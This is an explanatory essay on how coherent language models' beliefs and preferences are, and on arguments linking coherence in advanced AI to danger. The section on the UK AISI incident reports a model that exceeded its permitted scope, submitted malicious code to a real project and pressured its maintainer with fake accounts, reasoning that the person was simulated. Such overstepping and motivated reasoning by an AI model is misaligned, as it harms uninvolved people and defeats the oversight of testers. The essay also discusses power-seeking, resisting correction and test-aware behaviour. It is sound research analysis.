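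A model trained to continue ordinary text learns to imitate what people say, including their goals and deceptions. Bengio and colleagues would therefore convert most text into records that someone said something. For example, they would replace the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward with a record that the Society said so in a certain year. The truth of the claim is then a hidden variable, and the Predictor has to estimate the probability that the claim is true.

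The Predictor can answer directly, or it can average over possible explanations that a second component proposes. Bengio and colleagues expect direct answers to be fast but "potentially incoherent", and use the averages partly to correct this. A perfectly trained Predictor would give the same answer both ways, and Potash tested whether existing models do.

The guarantee concerns harm. Training must never reward a prediction for its effects on the world, and a guardrail withholds outputs that the Predictor itself considers too risky. A Predictor counts as dangerous if a specified harm would still be too likely behind this guardrail. Bengio and colleagues prove that, at any step of training,

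probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialized ones with about the same loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. As a made-up example, if R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million.

The safety argument depends on both factors in the inequality being small. Bengio and colleagues give reasons for this but no proof. They expect R to be small because the harms they consider would require the Predictor to make coordinated underestimates of risk across many questions, which random errors would hardly ever produce. They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards such a pattern. C could still be large if dangerous Predictors happened to share some feature that training favours for another reason.

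The guarantee also measures harm by the posterior and not by the truth, so even a perfect Predictor will miss a hazard that the data don't reveal. The guarantee assumes that nobody has slanted the prior or the data, and it doesn't cover misuse, hostile prompts or agents built around the Predictor.

The guarantee also does not include coherence. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the Predictor will never exactly represent a consistent distribution in practice, and they assume without proof that its answers approach the posterior as training continues. The guarantee does not cover honest mistakes, which would include scattered errors like those Potash found. A guardrail that relied on such answers could still misjudge a particular risk, and asking the Predictor again would not reveal a persistent error.

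## How coherent the preferences and actions of language models are

A model with inconsistent probabilities may still rank outcomes consistently, because choosing between two certain outcomes requires no probabilities. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues claimed that language models have consistent rankings, and that larger models have more coherent ones.

### Fitting a ranking to forced choices

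Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly showed a model two outcomes and made it choose one. They drew on 510 outcomes in 30 categories, according to Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*. The next step is to look for a single list of scores, or utilities, that would explain all the choices. In the simplest version, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of choosing outcome i over outcome j is

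1 / (1 + e^−(uᵢ − uⱼ)),

where uᵢ and uⱼ are their utilities. Equal utilities give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Mazeika and colleagues used a close relative, Thurstone's model, which adds random noise to each utility and picks the higher total. In both models the underlying preferences are perfectly transitive, and any apparent cycle is due to noise. To test the fit, researchers hold some choices back and check whether the utilities predict them.

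Models pass this test easily, but fully coherent preferences must also maximize expected utility, which constrains choices between gambles. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted rankings for seven models in four areas: religions, animal species, countries and public policies. The rankings predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average, and 88.9% in the worst case.

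### Rankings that don't work as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the models would work harder for the outcomes they ranked highly. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. In the prompt, they promised the model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of its own ranking. Three other language models then compared the two entries, one for each kind of outcome, without seeing the promises.

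| Difference between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first entry |
| --- | --- |
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51% |
| With or without an exhortation to do well | 77% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61% |
| Harmful cause or no stated cause | 41% |

The models' own rankings made no detectable difference to the quality of their work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas the exhortation improved it in 25. That improvement shows that the models had room to do better, so the lack of difference can't be explained by their always doing their best. They also took some account of what the sponsor would fund, because they did worse work for harmful causes.

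The rankings may matter more when the task is to choose or recommend something. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences showed up in their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on their task performance. A consistent ranking is therefore weak evidence that a model will put effort into bringing about what it ranks highly.

### Better and worse versions of the same outcome

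A ranking fitted to a fixed list of outcomes may also fail to extend to new ones. Ajayi and colleagues reason that if a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took outcomes from the original list and had a language model write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, varying only the feature that made the outcome desirable. Each outcome and its six variants formed a seven-step ladder, and 100 ladders remained after people and another model checked them.

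Each model compared every step of each ladder with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. The seven win rates for each ladder and alternative form a curve, which should never fall from one step to the next. The table below shows the share of curves that passed for three sizes of GPT-5.4.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
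| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |

Reasoning helped every model. Larger size did not always help, since the largest model did worse than the middle one in both modes. This is evidence against the claim that coherence grows with scale, at least within this family.

The scores are low partly because the test is strict. A curve has six steps, and it fails if any step drops by even one win in 20. If each step independently had a 95% chance of not going down, only 74% of curves would pass. The score for GPT-5.4 Mini with reasoning is therefore compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's results, in which a ranking predicted 94% of the same model's held-out choices. By the same calculation, Nano's 25% corresponds to about an 80% chance per step, which is much less coherent. A model could also fail because it disagreed with the checkers about which version was better.

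Models are more consistent when the options differ only in a few numbers. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments described by their expected return and risk. The choices were almost perfectly transitive, and the models avoided options that were worse in both respects. But moving an option to a different place in the list, or adding a third option that was clearly worse than one of the original two, could change how strongly a model preferred one of those two to the other. These changes affected the choice only when the model was nearly indifferent.

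Buchanan and Foster also show that when a model answers with a single token, its choice has exactly the form of a noisy utility comparison, because the usual sampling rule turns the network's scores for the tokens "A" and "B" into probabilities by the Bradley–Terry formula above. So for any one question, some utilities always fit the model's choice probabilities. The preferences are coherent only if the same utilities fit when the question changes.

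### Testing for a single noisy ranking

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested whether noise around one ranking can explain a model's inconsistencies. Seven open-weight models compared 50 items on each of four questions: which joke is funnier, which of two pedestrians a runaway car should hit, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Every model compared all 1,225 pairs for each question, in both orders and under four wordings.

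Some of the results were cyclical. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. A few cycles could arise by chance, so Chawla and colleagues used a condition that choices have to satisfy if they come from a single ranking with some noise. Suppose a model chooses A over B 70% of the time, and B over C 60% of the time. A's lead over C is the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C, so the model should choose A over C at least 70% of the time. If it does so only 55% of the time, the shortfall is 15 percentage points.

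The test has three steps:

1. Calculate the average shortfall over all triples of items.
2. Fit a curve that predicts how often one item beats another from the difference in their overall win rates. The curve can have any shape as long as it never falls, so it stands in for any single ranking with any common form of noise.
3. Simulate 1,000 sets of choices from the curve, and check whether they have shortfalls as large as the real one.

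In nearly all cases they did not. The excess also remained when Chawla and colleagues looked at one wording and one order at a time, so differences in wording and order didn't cause it. It ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas. With violations this small, a single ranking can predict most choices correctly and still fail the test.

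The test assumes that the noise is equally large for every item. Suppose A and C have average utilities of 1 and 0, each with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1, while B has a utility of exactly 0.9. The agent chooses B over C 82% of the time but A over C only 76% of the time. This is a shortfall even though there is only one ranking. But unequal noise of this kind cannot produce an outright cycle like GPT-OSS's, so it can't explain everything Chawla and colleagues found.

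### Several rankings in one model

Their own explanation comes from voting theory. Suppose a model draws one of three rankings at random each time it answers: A–B–C, B–C–A or C–A–B. Each ranking is consistent, but two-thirds of the time the model will choose A over B, and the same is true for B over C and C over A. Someone could run a money pump by offering to swap A for C, C for B and B for A, each for a fee too small to change the model's choices.

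Language models might plausibly work this way, because they learn from text by millions of people with incompatible values. Chawla and colleagues describe each choice as follows:

1. The model draws one of up to five rankings, each with its own probability.
2. With some probability, it ignores the ranking and picks at random.
3. Otherwise, it chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, using that ranking's utilities.

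They then estimate the probabilities and utilities from the choices, and summarize the result as an effective number of rankings. This number equals the actual number of rankings if they are equally probable, and is lower otherwise. For instance, people's answers to the moral dilemmas fit three rankings with probabilities of 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15, which gives an effective number of 2.6.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
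| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 1.1 |

\* The estimation procedure did not settle reliably.

One ranking is enough, or nearly so, in nine of the 28 cases. On the moral dilemmas, Gemma 4 has a single ranking that protects children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. This resembles the most common ranking among people. Gemma 4 shows no sign of the second most common human ranking, which protects doctors and executives instead.

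When a model has several rankings for a factual question, they indicate confusion about particular items rather than a mixture of values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B puts Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its rankings, which have a combined probability of 41%, and 41st in its main one.

The evidence against one noisy ranking is stronger than the evidence for several. On simulated data, the procedure recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five, so the values near 5 are best read as "many". Even where the procedure finds only one ranking, the choices fail the noise test. For example, OLMo's choices about half-lives have one of the larger excess shortfalls, nearly 8 points, but the procedure found just one ranking there, so several rankings can't explain the shortfall.

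Chawla and colleagues also tested predictions for pairs of items left out of the fitting. In most cases, the mixture of rankings predicted these pairs at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas. It gained little or nothing on jokes and cities, although the fitted mixture had more than one ranking there for most models. They add that noise shared between similar items could look like several rankings, and that nobody has yet found the rankings inside the networks.

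If the rankings are real, they differ from the fragments in theories of divided belief, because these models seem to switch rankings at random while the wording and order stay the same.

### Errors that vary from run to run

An agent can also act inconsistently by failing at the same task in different ways. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed a "hot mess" theory that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently. In a survey, one group ranked animals, humans, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

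Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced such impressions with a measurement. They ran a model many times on the same task and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error. If the correct answer is 10, four runs might give these results:

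| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12, 12, 12, 12 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 10, 14, 10, 14 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 8, 12, 8, 12 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs, and questions about AI safety. For multiple-choice questions they used a version of the formula based on relative entropy, and for software they compared which automatic tests each attempt passed.

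Error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so difficulty alone could explain the rise. Hägele and colleagues therefore also compared longer and shorter runs on the same question. The longer runs were about as accurate but more error-incoherent.

This still doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency, because an uncertain model may both reason longer and give more varied answers. When Hägele and colleagues gave the models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly in all of them except Sonnet 4.

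In the Qwen3 family, larger models were less error-incoherent than smaller ones on easy general-knowledge questions but equally or more error-incoherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Larger models also made smaller errors at every level of difficulty. Error-incoherence can rise even when variance falls, because it measures variance as a share of total error. For example, if bias² falls from 4 to 1 and variance falls from 4 to 2, error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.67 although the answers have become more consistent.

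Averaging several runs removes variance but not bias. In the second row of the table, averaging four independent runs would reduce the variance from 4 to 1 and error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. An agent that acts in the world often can't average several runs, because it can't undo its first attempt.

### What error-incoherence leaves out

Hägele and colleagues concluded that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, it will probably do so inconsistently rather than by pursuing a stable wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that a share of the error does not measure its size. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost completely error-incoherent but would hardly ever fail, while a rock would count as perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that it would be much better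 to have a model with errors like those in the first example. He also expects measured trends to predict the behaviour of future systems better than thought experiments do. In the comments on the post, someone writing for the paper's team agreed that parts of the text overstated what the results imply for superintelligence.

Another commenter objected that the defined term has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. It also differs from the incoherence of credences. An agent that gives A a credence of 0.6 and not-A a credence of 0.5 in every run has an error-incoherence of zero. If it instead gives them 0.6 and 0.4 in one run and 0.5 and 0.5 in the next, its error-incoherence is positive, although its credences are coherent in each run.

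*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the paper's experiments do not establish its conclusion. One reason for doubt is that every task had a clear correct answer, and Hägele and colleagues believe that none involved a badly chosen training objective. They acknowledge that bias could come to dominate as a model improves if its developers trained it towards the wrong objective. The results are therefore good evidence about how these models fail at exams and programming, but they don't show how often a model will consistently pursue something its developers didn't intend.

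### An attack that the model itself called harmful

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. It went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst of these, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The attack did no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

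In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed this run in a simulation. A model on a long task works partly from a summary of what it has done so far. They took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

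With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. It usually stopped attacking only when Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depends on the question they were asked. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

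If an agent cares more about finishing its task than about the harm an action causes, it can call the action harmful and still perform it without being incoherent. However, Mythos 5 also seemed to judge the facts differently while attacking. Its reasoning often described the maintainer as simulated, sometimes after the summary had made clear that the maintainer was a real person. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI assistants, although many human programmers keep such files.

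When Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether the maintainer was real, every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the answer that would justify the attack. They regard this as a form of motivated reasoning, much like Carlos's belief that he will pass his driving test. But motivated reasoning can't explain every case, since in many runs the models attacked without considering real-world harm.

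The incident also shows that error-incoherence has little to do with this kind of conflict. Mythos 5 attacked every time in the replays with 16 additions, so its behaviour had no variance. But its actions were inconsistent with the judgement it gave when asked, a more serious version of the gap between stated probabilities and medical decisions in the previous section.

In a further test with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in 1% or less. When Mythos 5 didn't try, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning rather than harm, so even then its behaviour usually didn't come from the judgement it expressed when questioned.

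Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in either experiment, which is consistent with its answers. But it also showed more awareness in its reasoning that someone might be testing its alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether it would behave the same way when it didn't suspect a test.

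## Arguments from coherence to danger in advanced AI

Current language models have only partly coherent beliefs and preferences. A long-standing argument predicts that advanced AI will have fully coherent preferences, and that this will make it dangerous. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro put forward an early version in 2007 and 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the risks of advanced AI, later developed it. It runs roughly as follows:

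1. An agent that cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility will sometimes pursue a dominated strategy, a course of action that another available one beats by the agent's own preferences.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So it will be representable as maximizing expected utility.
4. Agents that maximize expected utility tend to seek power and resist correction.

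The reason for the fourth step is that money, computing power and influence help with almost any goal, and an agent can no longer pursue its current goal if someone switches it off or reprograms it. An AI with a slightly wrong utility function would then have a reason to stop people from correcting that function.

### A money pump with three fruits

The money pump is the standard argument for the first premise. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the example of an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. Suppose the agent has an apple, and a trader charges 0.01 for each swap.

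1. The agent pays 0.01 to swap the apple for a quince.
2. It pays 0.01 to swap the quince for a pear.
3. It pays 0.01 to swap the pear for an apple.

The agent is back where it started, but 0.03 poorer. It could have kept the apple and the money.

An agent that knows the offers in advance may be able to avoid this. Suppose the trader leaves after any refusal. The agent can see that if it held the pear, it would pay for the apple. Accepting the pear would therefore leave it with the apple, and it would rather keep the quince. So it pays once, for the quince, and refuses the pear.

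*Money Pump with Foresight* points out that this defence fails against a persistent trader, who makes three offers whatever the agent does, each time offering the fruit the agent prefers to the one it has. The agent will accept the last offer, because nothing comes after it. Knowing this, it expects to end up two steps further round the cycle if it accepts the second offer, and one step further if it refuses. It prefers the fruit two steps on, so it will accept. At the first offer, accepting therefore means ending up with an apple, and refusing means ending up with a pear. The agent prefers the apple, so it accepts, knowingly paying three times to end up with the fruit it started with.

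Critics replied that this reasoning requires the agent to trust that it will be rational later, even at points it could reach only by acting irrationally. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) avoids this problem with a pump in which the recommended move at every point ends the trading. An agent that makes a plan and sticks to it can still escape the pump, although Gustafsson (2022) argues against such resolve in a chapter of *Money-Pump Arguments*.

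The case against cyclical preferences is therefore fairly strong. But an agent can have no cycles and still not maximize expected utility.

### Preferences with gaps

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences between gambles maximize the expectation of some utility function if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
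- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with a third, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them the agent prefers.
- Continuity: very small changes in probability don't abruptly reverse a preference.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that the first premise of the coherence argument is false, because no theorem shows that every agent that violates these axioms is liable to pursue dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about losses. The Dutch book theorem is, but it constrains only credences. The complete class theorem from statistics comes closest, since it shows that a policy is undominated only if it maximizes expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

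Thornley's main objection concerns completeness. Someone may be unable to rank nursing against teaching as a career. If they were indifferent, an extra dollar a year for nursing would make them prefer it, but it probably wouldn't. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. No single utility function can represent it, because teaching would need the same utility as nursing both with and without the extra dollar, even though the person prefers nursing with it.

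A money pump against such an agent needs only two trades. Let A− be A with a small fee deducted, and suppose the agent has no preference between B and either A or A−. It may swap A for B and then B for A−, ending up worse off than it started, though its preferences don't require either swap. Thornley proposes a rule that prevents this loss, under which the agent never settles on an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A, the agent can keep B but must refuse A−. If its strict preferences are transitive and it knows which trades are coming, the rule never requires it to act against a preference.

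Gustafsson disagrees, and offers what he considers compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, along with an argument for continuity that is almost a money pump. According to Thornley, the arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they can't be used against an agent with incomplete preferences. Gustafsson's arguments are also about what rationality requires. Even if he is right, predicting that an AI system will meet those requirements would take a further argument.

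Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, point out that such preferences are everywhere in ordinary life, and argue for revising decision theory to cover them. The decision rules for credal sets already do part of this. An agent whose credences in A range from 0.5 to 0.6 may have no preference between keeping 0.55 and spending it on a ticket that pays 1 if A is true. This agent too can avoid sure losses by planning ahead.

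### Whether agents gain by filling the gaps

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that an agent with gaps has a reason to get rid of them. They picture the agent as two people, John and David, who must share a pizza and swap it for another only if both agree. Leaving out the toppings they rank alike, their utilities are:

| Topping | John | David |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
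| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so the pair can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

They can do better with a contract. Suppose they expect 20 chances to swap mushroom for anchovy and 40 to swap anchovy for pepperoni. John agrees never to veto the first kind, and David agrees to toss a coin at the start and give up his veto on the second kind if it lands heads. On average they gain 20 anchovy pizzas and lose 20, which in effect turns 20 mushroom pizzas into pepperoni. John and David each gain 20 units of expected utility. If David's coin lands heads, the pair now has a complete ranking, with pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that preferences with gaps of this kind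 are unstable, and that an agent that can change itself will tend to become a utility maximizer.

Thornley replied in the comments on the post that this depends on the veto rule, which is applied to one swap at a time. He suggested comparing whole sequences of trades instead. The agent rules out any sequence if another available one is at least as good by both utility functions and better by one, and chooses freely among the rest. If the agent knows that it can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, it won't stay with mushroom, and it doesn't need a contract. If it can't foresee the second swap, it will miss the pepperoni, but it won't know what it missed and so has no reason to change its preferences.

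Wentworth objected that a far-sighted agent may still not know which trades it will be offered. Thornley answers by treating the uncertain future as a gamble. Suppose the agent can swap mushroom for anchovy now, and there is a 50% chance that someone will later offer pepperoni for the anchovy. If the agent plans to accept that offer, the first swap is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2 to John, the same as keeping mushroom. It is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 to David, who values mushroom at 1. Thornley's rule then forbids keeping the mushroom pizza. If the chance of a later offer is below 50%, John does worse by swapping, and the agent may either swap or keep the mushroom pizza.

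The reply seems to succeed for an agent that plans. But Thornley accepts that the agent's past choices gradually restrict its later ones, so it may eventually act as though its preferences were complete, although this could take a very long time. He also accepts that the contract argument works in one situation, when a far-sighted designer or training process sets the preferences of a short-sighted agent and expects some trades to be more likely than others. That could describe how AI systems are trained, in which case the gaps may close because of how people build the agent, without the agent finding fault with its own preferences.

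The dispute matters in practice because Thornley hopes to use gaps to keep AI under control. An agent with no preference between being shut down sooner and being shut down later might not go to any trouble to prevent a shutdown. Such a design would be fragile if agents tended to fill in their gaps.

### Any behaviour maximizes something

The AI researcher Rohin Shah raised a different objection, to the step from expected utility to danger. Grace (2021) recounts his point in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. For example, a robot that just twitches on the floor maximizes a function that gives each action a utility of 1 if it is what the robot would do after exactly that history, and 0 otherwise. Even the fruit trader's victim could be maximizing utility if it likes going round in circles, just as people pay to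 visit Paris and then pay again to come home.

So a proof that advanced AI will maximize some utility function wouldn't show that it will seek power, because that depends on which function it maximizes. The twitching robot has no use for money, because its utility function rewards only the twitches it would make anyway. But a robot that wanted to twitch as many times as possible over the next thousand years would want spare parts and have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off.

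The objection no longer works if the AI cares only about future states of the world and not about how they come about. For such an AI, paying to return to the same state is a waste. But whether an AI cares only about future states depends on how people build and train it, and cannot be derived from a coherence theorem. Shah agrees that people may well build AI systems with goals, and objects only to the claim that this follows from the mathematics.

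Grace accepts that coherence doesn't logically imply having goals, but argues that it can make goals more likely. Her reply depends on distinguishing behaviour from what produces it. Two couples may be sitting in parked cars, one happily chatting and the other unable to agree on where to drive. The cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settle their disagreement. Similarly, if the twitching robot has conflicting urges, it has a reason to change, even though an observer could invent a utility function under which its twitches are optimal.

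Grace's more realistic example is a shopping assistant that agrees to buy a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. Its owner now pays $6 a week for a membership with morning classes they can't attend. If the assistant just wants its owner to have money and a good membership, it is failing by its own standards.

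Grace expects that an agent that removes such conflicts will usually stay much the same but waste less. If it used to value a red ball at anywhere from 10 to 15 blue ones, it is more likely to settle on 12 than to acquire an unrelated desire. Because it wastes less, it pushes the world more forcefully in some direction, so Grace thinks pressure towards coherence is also, on average, pressure towards pursuing goals.

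This is a plausible account of agents that already have something like goals. It is harder to apply to language models, because applying it requires a way to identify an agent's preferences apart from its behaviour. The rankings that researchers fit to models' choices are one candidate, but they had no detectable effect on how hard the models worked. Grace herself says the strength of the pressure is unknown, and that it has evidently not been enough to make humans coherent.

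### Whether advanced AI will avoid exploitation

Grace describes three ways in which the pressure could act. An agent could reform itself, its makers could reform it, or more coherent agents could outcompete it. AI Impacts lists what the first of these requires:

- The agent can detect the inconsistency.
- The likely losses are large enough for it to give the problem priority.
- The prospect of loss motivates it to become coherent. It might instead conclude that losing the money was fine, since every trade was an improvement.
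- It can change its own preferences.

An agent that loses money to the fruit trader will often find it easier to stop dealing with fruit traders than to change its preferences. This protects it from only one money pump, but leaves it with much less reason to make a more thorough repair. The second premise is therefore more plausible for large, frequent losses than for dominated strategies in general.

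For today's models, the second route matters more than the first, because developers decide what to retrain. They will fix a shopping assistant that wastes customers' money, but they have less reason to fix an inconsistency that harms nobody, and some reason to keep one that makes the system easier to correct.

### When the agent's beliefs conflict too

The coherence argument is mostly about preferences, but maximizing expected utility also requires coherent credences. If an agent's beliefs are inconsistent as well as its preferences, the process of reaching a single utility function becomes longer and less predictable.

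Repairing inconsistent beliefs takes computation, and the general problem is NP-hard. Even the best program for a given machine may therefore leave some conflicts unresolved, as the quick ticket-buying program with credences of 0.6 and 0.5 did.

That example also shows that incoherence guarantees losses only if someone arranges the right trades. *Money Pump with Foresight* compares its pump with a Dutch book of bets made at different times, and finds that both need a persistent exploiter. The paper takes this as a reason to doubt that exploitability proves irrationality. An AI system that deals with millions of strangers will probably meet persistent exploiters more often than most people do, particularly if the exploiters can question copies of it in private first. But the pressure from exploiters will be strongest where there is money to be made, and may be absent elsewhere.

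Repair can also go in several directions. The fruit trader's victim can break its cycle by reversing any one of its three preferences:

| Preference reversed | Resulting order |
| --- | --- |
| Quince over apple | apple, pear, quince |
| Apple over pear | pear, quince, apple |
| Pear over quince | quince, apple, pear |

All three results are coherent, and each ranks a different fruit first. The original preferences don't determine which one the agent will adopt. Grace likewise suggests that the outcome depends on the agent's design.

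Conflicting beliefs add to the ways an agent could become coherent. Suppose an agent will pay 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if A is true, and 0.50 for one that pays 1 if A is false. It might correct its credences in A and not-A to 0.6 and 0.4, in which case it would buy a ticket on A for 0.55, or to 0.5 and 0.5, in which case it would refuse. Or it might keep both prices by adopting credences of 0.6 and 0.4 and turning its mistaken belief into a new desire, so that it values a win on not-A at 1.25 instead of 1 (0.4 × 1.25 = 0.50).

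How an agent resolves an inconsistency in its beliefs could matter a great deal for safety. When researchers questioned Claude Mythos 5 about its attack on a software project, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person, yet while attacking it often reasoned that the person was simulated. An agent could remove this conflict by giving up the attack or by becoming convinced that the people it harms are not real. Both changes would make it more coherent, so pressure towards coherence alone doesn't favour the safer one.

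### Selection for success

Another argument that advanced AI could be dangerous doesn't rely on coherence theorems. Developers train AI systems to succeed at tasks, and systems that succeed at difficult tasks may have dangerous abilities whether or not their preferences satisfy any axioms.

*Math for AI safety* presents selection as a reason to expect utility maximizers. Competition removes agents that give up resources to cycle through the same options, and reinforcement learning scores an agent's actions with an explicit numerical reward. But the survey also notes that a trained agent often doesn't adopt this reward as its own goal, especially in situations unlike those in training. Selection also acts only on what affects the score, so it tends to remove a cycle that lowers reward during training but has no direct effect on one that never occurs there.

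*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes part of this route precise with a theorem about what successful agents must have learned. The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states, where the agent can reach any state from any other and always sees which state it is in. An action taken in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. A goal may be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences.

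The theorem applies to any agent that meets a regret bound, which limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent. For every goal with at most n sub-goals in sequence,

P(the agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent succeeds).

If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would succeed 90% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can work out the environment's probabilities. If an action leads to a certain state with probability p, the error in the estimate of p is at most

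√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and observing which alternative it pursues. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door with some probability. With its first move, the agent must commit to getting either at most 30 openings or more than 30 from the next 100 pulls. A competent agent will choose the more likely outcome. When other numbers replace 30, the agent's choice will switch near 100 times the true probability. Its choices therefore reveal how often the lever works, even if the agent never states a probability.

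The table below gives the largest possible error for p = 0.5.

| Sub-goals in sequence (n) | Failure bound (δ) | Largest error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 101 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 101 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 10,001 | 0.9 | 0.02 |

The agent in the last row may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but its choices still contain an accurate model of the environment because its tasks are very long. By contrast, an agent that pursues only immediate results need not have learned any of the probabilities, even if it is optimal, because it only needs to know which action is best.

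Few real agents meet a bound that covers every goal. Richens and colleagues therefore trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. A simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

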